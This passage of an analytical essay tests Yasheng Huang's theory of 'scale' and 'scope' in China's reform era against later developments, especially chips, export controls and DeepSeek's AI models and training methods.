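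Two of these examples fall outside Huang's reform era. Chinese operators launched 5G services in 2019, and the health codes appeared in 2020. Huang could answer that the companies had built their abilities before 2018. But if the effects of scope last for years after it disappears, a success or failure soon after 2018 is weak evidence about whether losing it did harm.

The examples also stretch "scope" beyond the differences of opinion and values that Huang began with. A private company that builds a single national tracking system adds technical skill, but it is hard to see what diversity it adds. By this point scope covers rival provinces, divided leaders, academic freedom, foreign courts, foreign suppliers and private ownership. Almost any successful Chinese industry had at least one of these, so Huang's claim that scale works only with scope risks fitting any outcome. A researcher could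 test it by scoring each industry in, say, 1995 on state funding and separately on foreign partners, overseas-trained staff and private competitors. If Huang is right, industries with plenty of state funding and little of the rest should have fallen behind by 2018.

### Why the era ends in 2018

In 2018 China abolished the two-term limit for its president, which allowed Xi Jinping to stay on. Huang calls this "almost like the operational definition" of the end of the reform era. In ChinaTalk's *Why China Stopped Liberalizing*, he says Xi also dropped mandatory retirement, stopped treating growth as the party's main goal and moved away from cooperation with the West. The leaders who took over in 1989 had reversed the political reforms of Zhao Ziyang, who was ousted as party leader that year. Those who took over in 2002 tightened controls on social media and charities. Neither group changed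 Deng's rules about stepping down. Huang therefore sees Xi as continuing in his predecessors' direction but breaking more sharply with the past.

As Kuo noted, the term limit had applied only to the presidency. The constitution never limited the terms of the party leader, who has more power. The year 2018 marks a political change reasonably well, but it marks the loss of scope less well, because scope shrank in stages. The political variety of the 1980s ended in 1989, while Hong Kong kept much of its autonomy until the National Security Law of 2020. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hong Kong* (2024) says the law damaged the city's standing as a business hub, but that residents still had a freely convertible currency and a comparatively uncensored internet.

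Lawfare's *A Civilization of Exams*, a sympathetic review, accepts Huang's view that Deng balanced scale and scope and that Xi upset the balance, though it wrongly dates the end of term limits to 2023. Kuo was less sure, and asked whether corruption had become so bad by 2012 that China needed more scale. If so, this would give Huang's theory the example it needs of too much scope doing harm. Huang agrees that corruption was pervasive, and he concedes that inequality fell under Xi and that the poorest fifth of the population did better. But he thinks Xi could have achieved this without centralising power. He would have offered an amnesty to officials who returned their assets by a fixed date, followed by public disclosure and more media scrutiny. He therefore blames corruption on too little scope, which leaves his theory without a modern Chinese example of too much. He did agree with Kuo that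 the violent Han–Sui interregnum may have been an early example.

Zhang Jun and Casas Klett, who reviewed the book for Project Syndicate, are more hopeful. They expect China's traditional values to shape its future, and they see "grit – not rigidity" as central to its political economy. They credit Huang with the point about values, which is odd because he based his theory on the exams in order to avoid explaining China by its values.

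### Could the state, catch-up or schooling explain the growth?

Huang's main opponents, including Keyu Jin of the London School of Economics, give the state more credit than he does. By Huang's account, Jin argues that China grew without needing the rule of law or market finance. He replies that she mistakes the freedom to get around the system for a virtue of the system. Their views may be closer than this suggests. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Keyu Jin*, she discusses the "mayor economy", in which local officials compete to raise GDP, and Huang counts much the same competition as scope.

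In AI Proem's *What the U.S. Misreads About China’s Tech Rise with Kyle Chan*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution attributes China's rise to a system of connected industries, including batteries, electric cars and robotics, rather than to any single company or breakthrough. Yasheng Huang's examples don't easily explain such a system, because a Hong Kong listing can help one company but cannot coordinate a dozen industries. In AI Proem's *China’s internet ecosystem, manufacturing base, batteries, EVs, robotics, and semiconductor*, the independent technology analyst TP Huang says that censorship and protectionism, along with local engineering talent and fierce competition, helped create Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. If so, the state helped some of the companies on Yasheng Huang's list by keeping out foreign rivals and ideas.

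Yasheng Huang does not deny that state support helped, and he told Kuo that he was adding a layer to the usual explanation, not replacing it. He also argues that when China fully embraced the idea that the state drives growth, productivity collapsed even though GDP kept rising for a while. That would be strong evidence if the dates fit, but he gives no dates or figures in the interview. If the collapse began well before 2018, it happened during the years when he says China had the balance right.

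Catch-up is another possible explanation. A poor country can grow quickly by adopting technology that richer countries have already developed, as South Korea and Taiwan did under autocratic governments in the 1960s and 1970s. Huang's own remark to Kuo about the atomic bomb supports this reading. He said that "rebels create, conformists replicate", meaning that the American project needed dissenters, but the Soviet Union and China could copy the result with conformists. By the same logic, if most of China's growth after 1978 came from adopting existing technology, scale might have been enough for much of it.

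Huang thinks human capital, meaning people's education and skills, explains China's lead over India better than autocracy does, and he notes that both fast- and slow-growing countries have had autocratic governments. But schooling cannot explain the timing, since much of China's progress in literacy came under Mao. Catch-up cannot explain it either, because China was just as far behind in 1970. Both explanations require a change around 1978, and the obvious candidate is the opening to the outside world.

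That opening brought in foreign machines, markets and know-how at the same time as foreign law and academic freedom. Huang's theory gives special importance to the law and academic freedom, while a theory of catch-up requires only the machines, markets and know-how. The best evidence would come from comparing companies that bought foreign technology but kept their finances and legal registration on the mainland with similar companies that moved to Hong Kong. If the mainland companies did as well, borrowed scope mattered less than Huang thinks.

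## Frontier technology and AI since 2018

Huang thinks that China succeeded before 2018 by combining government support with freedoms it found largely abroad, and that it has since been losing those freedoms. In his 2023 interview with The China Project, he said that "you only have the government support left". Asking whether China could keep up its earlier rate of success, he answered, "My conjecture is no." Kuo mentioned a rival view, that China had enjoyed these freedoms for long enough to "run on fumes" for a while. Huang asked how it could do that with semiconductors, which he called "a highly collaborative industry". No country makes the most advanced chips alone. Factories in Taiwan and South Korea rely on Dutch machines and largely American design software.

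The forecast is hard to test because Huang gave no date and no measure of success. The view Kuo mentioned makes it harder still, since any success in the next few years could result from earlier freedoms. The remark about semiconductors and the premise that China has little left except government support are more specific, and the premise could be wrong even if the forecast turns out right.

### Rebels and conformists

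At the end of the same interview, Huang recommended *American Prometheus*, a biography of Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Huang had noticed that many scientists in the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, were communists or sympathisers, and he guessed that the scientists who later built the Soviet and Chinese bombs were communists too. But a communist was a rebel in the United States and a conformist in the Soviet Union or China. Huang's line about rebels and conformists comes from this contrast, which he said was his own idea, not the book's.

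Huang connects the line with the investor Peter Thiel's phrase "zero to one", which means making something new instead of extending what already exists. Huang thinks going from zero to one takes a rebel who will break with current methods, while replication requires conformity. If he is right, a country with too little scope could still catch up quickly but would struggle to be the first to develop new technology.

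The bomb is an awkward example, because political dissent and scientific originality are different things. The Manhattan Project was also a secret army programme, whose physicists could argue with one another about physics but could not publish their work or discuss it with outsiders. Invention may therefore need only the freedom to disagree about technical matters within a team, which a one-party state could allow without tolerating any political opposition.

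### What Huang has said about AI and research ties

Huang was more optimistic about Chinese technology in December 2018. In *China vs. the US* (Knight 2018), an interview for MIT Technology Review, he said China was "surging ahead" in AI and big data. These fields suited the government's aims, such as its "social credit" system for rating the conduct of people and companies, and developers could "plunge ahead" without privacy complaints or regulation. He expected progress in anything that needed a lot of capital and served the party's goals, including quantum computing and "maybe even microchips". He also said that Chinese manufacturers depended heavily on the United States, Japan and South Korea for key components.

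In 2018, Huang attributed China's progress in AI to state support and a lack of constraints, which is close to what he calls scale. By 2023, he was using microchips as an example of why state support would not be enough. These views are compatible because an industry can advance with public money, but more slowly than it would with foreign partners. The United States had also restricted sales of advanced chips to China in the meantime, which gave him a good reason to change his mind.

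He later told ChinaTalk that he was pessimistic about China "under the current policy model". He thinks the model puts too much emphasis on industrial policy and high technology, and too little on consumer demand and small businesses. In his view, China's leaders fear a Soviet-style collapse but prescribe "a Brezhnev-style solution", meaning the political and economic control that accompanied Soviet stagnation under Leonid Brezhnev. He still counted entrepreneurship, human capital and international ties among China's strengths.

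Searches under Huang's name in English and Chinese found no statement from 2024 to 2026 about chips or the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The outline of his December 2024 talk in London, On Humans' *Live from London* (2024), covers scale and scope but not AI. The publisher's page for his 2026 book mentions China's "huge investments in AI", but the phrase comes from an endorsement by the economist Daron Acemoglu. Applying Huang's framework to recent AI is therefore an inference rather than a report of his views.

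Huang told Kuo that the United States should collaborate with anybody on open science, including China, because everyone benefits from it, but that "we can have a debate" about sensitive technology. In 2018 he argued that tighter immigration rules would damage the United States more than China, since much of MIT's best research involved Chinese students and professors. He did not deny that some visitors might be spies, but he wanted better vigilance and law enforcement instead of a ban. A Hoover Institution panel introduced him as president of the Asian American Scholar Forum, which promotes open science and defends the civil rights of Asian American scientists.

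Huang's line between science and sensitive technology is hard to draw in AI. A paper on how to train a model is open science, but a rival company or an army can use the same method immediately. Keeping AI methods from China would require restricting the kind of open publication Huang wants to protect.

Official scientific ties have lasted better than his 2023 premise suggests. Later in the same interview, he welcomed a six-month renewal of the US–China science agreement. According to the Center for American Progress, the two governments extended it for five years in December 2024, with stronger protection for intellectual property and national security. But CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* notes that the State Department later threatened to "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas. The visas matter more to Huang's argument than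 the agreement does, because he thinks Chinese scientists gain academic freedom by moving to places that have it.

### The record by late 2026

AI researchers use "scaling" to mean training models with more computing power and data, while Huang uses "scale" to mean uniformity and the state's power to organise. A country can have one without the other. American companies have scaled up their computing with private money, although Huang says the United States lacks scale in his sense. China has plenty of it but too few advanced chips.

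By late 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were Chinese. They were some months behind the strongest American models, and the leading American labs had even better models that they had not released. China leads in open models partly because American companies chose to keep their best models closed.

If Chinese models always match what American models could do six months earlier, China is behind but improving at the same speed. Huang's forecast of a lower rate of success would require the gap to widen, so a steady gap is evidence against it. But a steady gap is just what we would expect from his remark about rebels and conformists, because a good replicator can follow closely without ever going first. The record on AI models so far fits that remark better than it fits the forecast.

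Huang's forecast looks more accurate on chips. In June 2025, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said the company's single chips were still a generation behind American ones. ChinaTalk's *Ren Zhengfei in the People's Daily* points out that Huawei had every incentive to play down its abilities while Washington was considering export controls. In July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said China's biggest gap with the United States was in computing resources, not talent or technology, according to minutes of an investor meeting cited in Zhang Yushuo's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Liang was raising money at the time, so he had a reason to say that money could fix the problem. Still, both men described a shortage of chips, the product Huang had picked out.

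The cause of China's chip shortage fits Huang's theory less well. A researcher interviewed by the Harvard Kennedy School says that American policy has slowed the leading Chinese labs. Export controls would have had much the same effect on a China with free universities and open debate. Huang could answer that a more liberal China would have alarmed Washington less, but then scope would have helped China get chips by improving its relations with the United States, not by making its engineers more creative. The shortage shows that China needs foreign suppliers, but it is weak evidence that Chinese engineers lack new ideas.

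Distillation is a more direct test of whether China is replicating. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. American companies, including OpenAI, have accused DeepSeek of doing this with their models. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

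Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of China's progress depends on distillation. If American companies managed to block it and the gap between the two countries then grew quickly, that would support the view that China mostly replicates.

### DeepSeek

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1, then OpenAI's leading model for step-by-step reasoning, at a small fraction of the price. On 27 January, the American chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, according to Stanford FSI's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*.

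The state did not pay for this success directly. Liang started DeepSeek in 2023 as a side project of High-Flyer, his hedge fund, which used AI to trade shares and funded the new company. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* says the fund also gave DeepSeek computing power and skilled staff. Lawfare gives the government more credit because the government had spent a decade directing money and incentives toward AI. It adds that a 2021 crackdown on speculative investment forced High-Flyer to change direction. If so, the state helped to create DeepSeek partly by making its founder's main business harder.

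DeepSeek relied on foreign chips, and Liang began collecting thousands of them from Nvidia as early as 2021. After the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips to China in 2022, Nvidia sold modified versions there, the A800 and H800, until Washington blocked those too in October 2023. Gregory Allen told Congress that Nvidia's disclosed sales to China over roughly the year between the two restrictions exceeded $9 billion. DeepSeek therefore succeeded before the controls had taken full effect, and its success is weak evidence of what a Chinese lab could do with only Chinese chips.

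DeepSeek's staff seem to have trained mostly in China. A 2025 report on its models by CCID, a think tank under China's industry ministry, profiles seven of them, listing five under Peking University, one under the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, and Liang under Zhejiang University. These seven are prominent and may not be typical of the company, and a degree from a Chinese university does not rule out time abroad. Still, their backgrounds differ from those of the scientists in Huang's account, who went to MIT and gained its freedoms.

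Junxiao Song, one of DeepSeek's principal researchers, fits Huang's story better. He earned his doctorate in Hong Kong under Palomar, who says in *My former PhD student Junxiao Song pushing the limits with DeepSeek* (2025) that Song proposed group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method DeepSeek has used for nearly all its models.

GRPO is a good example of how hard it is to separate creating from replicating. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives scores for them and becomes more likely to produce the kind that score well. To learn from a score, the training program needs to know whether it is better or worse than expected. An earlier method that OpenAI published in 2017, called PPO, usually trains a second model to estimate the expected score. GRPO does without the second model. The program has the main model answer the same question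 several times, and compares each answer with the rest of the group:

advantage of an answer = (its score − the group's average score) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose the model answers a mathematics question four times and gets it right once. Right answers score one point and wrong ones zero. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to reason as it did in the right answer. Leaving out the second model saves memory and computing power, which matters a great deal to a company short of chips.

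Song changed one part of an American method, and labs elsewhere found the change useful enough to adopt. Other parts of DeepSeek's work have a similar history. Its V3 model has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only a fraction of them for each word. This design, called a mixture of experts, dates from the early 1990s. In a Chinese review of DeepSeek's technical innovations, Wu, Liao and Zhao (2025) say that DeepSeek inherited the strengths of existing models and also made real advances in design and training efficiency. The often-quoted cost of about $5.5 million for V3 covers only the final training run, not the earlier research and experiments.

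The Hoover Institution's *China's AI Breakthrough* (2025) describes DeepSeek as replicating OpenAI's performance with fewer resources. This is a fair description of the result, but OpenAI had not published how it trained o1. DeepSeek's researchers knew that such a model was possible but had to work out much of the method themselves. Replication of this kind needs people who will try things that may fail, and Huang's sharp contrast between rebels and conformists does not easily account for such people.

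DeepSeek's way of working also looks like scope inside China. In CSET's *The Scientists Most Needed Today*, the neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo describes its small teams of young, ambitious researchers who work largely without supervision, and he wants Chinese academic programmes to copy them. Under Xi Jinping, DeepSeek's researchers were free to disagree about technical matters, as scientists were at Los Alamos. Huang's idea of scope is much broader and includes differences of ideology and values. If technical freedom is enough for good AI research, China may lose less than Huang expects by restricting other kinds of scope.

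DeepSeek also borrowed scope, but in a way that Huang's examples do not cover. The borrowers he describes studied at foreign universities, formed partnerships or registered companies in Hong Kong. Much of what DeepSeek needed was available in published papers and code, which a researcher in Hangzhou can read without a visa or a partner. Political separation from the West cuts off this kind of borrowing only if Western labs stop publishing. Huang's premise that China had only government support left was therefore too strong, at least for AI software. It is closer to the truth for chips, which cannot be obtained from published papers and code.

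One company is not enough evidence to judge how innovative a country is, and ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, an interview with the investor Kevin Xu, warns against generalising from DeepSeek. The company had an unusually rich and patient owner. A fairer test would compare Chinese labs that differ in funding, freedom from supervision and foreign training, including those that failed.

### Does it matter who invents first?

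Some writers accept that China is better at extending technology than at inventing it, and think this is an advantage. Huang Ping (2025), in *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, sees China's strength in applying AI (going "from 1 to 10") rather than inventing it (going from 0 to 1). Poo likewise cites DeepSeek as an example of China's historic skill at putting new technologies to wide practical use. The researcher in the Harvard interview argues that spreading AI through the economy will matter more than having the most capable model.

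Their argument is a serious challenge to Yasheng Huang because they accept his description of China but reject his pessimism. If a lab can copy a new model within months, being first brings little advantage, and the country that puts AI into the most factories and hospitals gains the most. Huang also gives more credit, in his own account of the reform era, to people who built businesses on existing technology than to inventors. He could answer that applying AI takes entrepreneurs too, and that current policy neglects them. The argument also depends on the lag staying short. If the leading labs use their best models to speed up their own research and keep those models private, a lag of a few months could become a much greater disadvantage.

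The economists Di Guo and Chenggang Xu are more pessimistic than Huang Ping and argue that China's institutions prevent it from leading. Xu helped develop the theory of regional competition that Yasheng Huang uses to explain the reform era, so he does not think Chinese institutions always hold the economy back. Weifeng Zhong of George Mason University's Mercatus Center takes a similar view in Li and Zhong's 2025 Chinese-language interview on how far innovation can go under the current system. He says two countries with the same capital, population and knowledge would produce very different amounts if their institutions differed. This is hard to dispute as a general point, but it does not show which institutions matter for AI. Anyone who claims that China cannot lead also needs to define leading, since Chinese companies already lead in open-weight models.

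Other researchers question whether China has lost as much variety as Yasheng Huang thinks. In *Red Open Source*, a master's thesis that compares DeepSeek with Alibaba's Qwen models, Tomek (2025) describes a "guerrilla" style of regulation, in which officials repeatedly adjust the rules and pursue both innovation and political control despite the tension between them. In the Sinica Podcast's *The Platform State*, the legal scholar Angela Zhang and her co-author Alex Yang compare the Chinese state to a company such as Apple, which sets standards for a system in which other firms compete fiercely. They think this helps explain how China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric cars even though its firms make little profit.

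In Yasheng Huang's terms, such a state supplies scale and leaves room for commercial scope. This is close to the balance he admires in the reform era, but it has continued past the date when he says that balance ended. He could reply that the state can withdraw this room at any time, and that companies will avoid risky projects because they know this. That is plausible, but Chinese AI companies have not been noticeably cautious.

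DeepSeek may soon provide a better test, because the Chinese state has moved to invest in it. In *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?*, Angela Zhang (2026) argues that the state aims to coordinate DeepSeek's products more closely with the rest of China's AI supply chain, and that outsiders should not dismiss the investment as waste. If Huang's framework is right, closer coordination should help DeepSeek's models run well on Chinese chips but make its research less original. Researchers could check this by comparing DeepSeek's published methods before and after the investment with those of Chinese rivals that stayed private.
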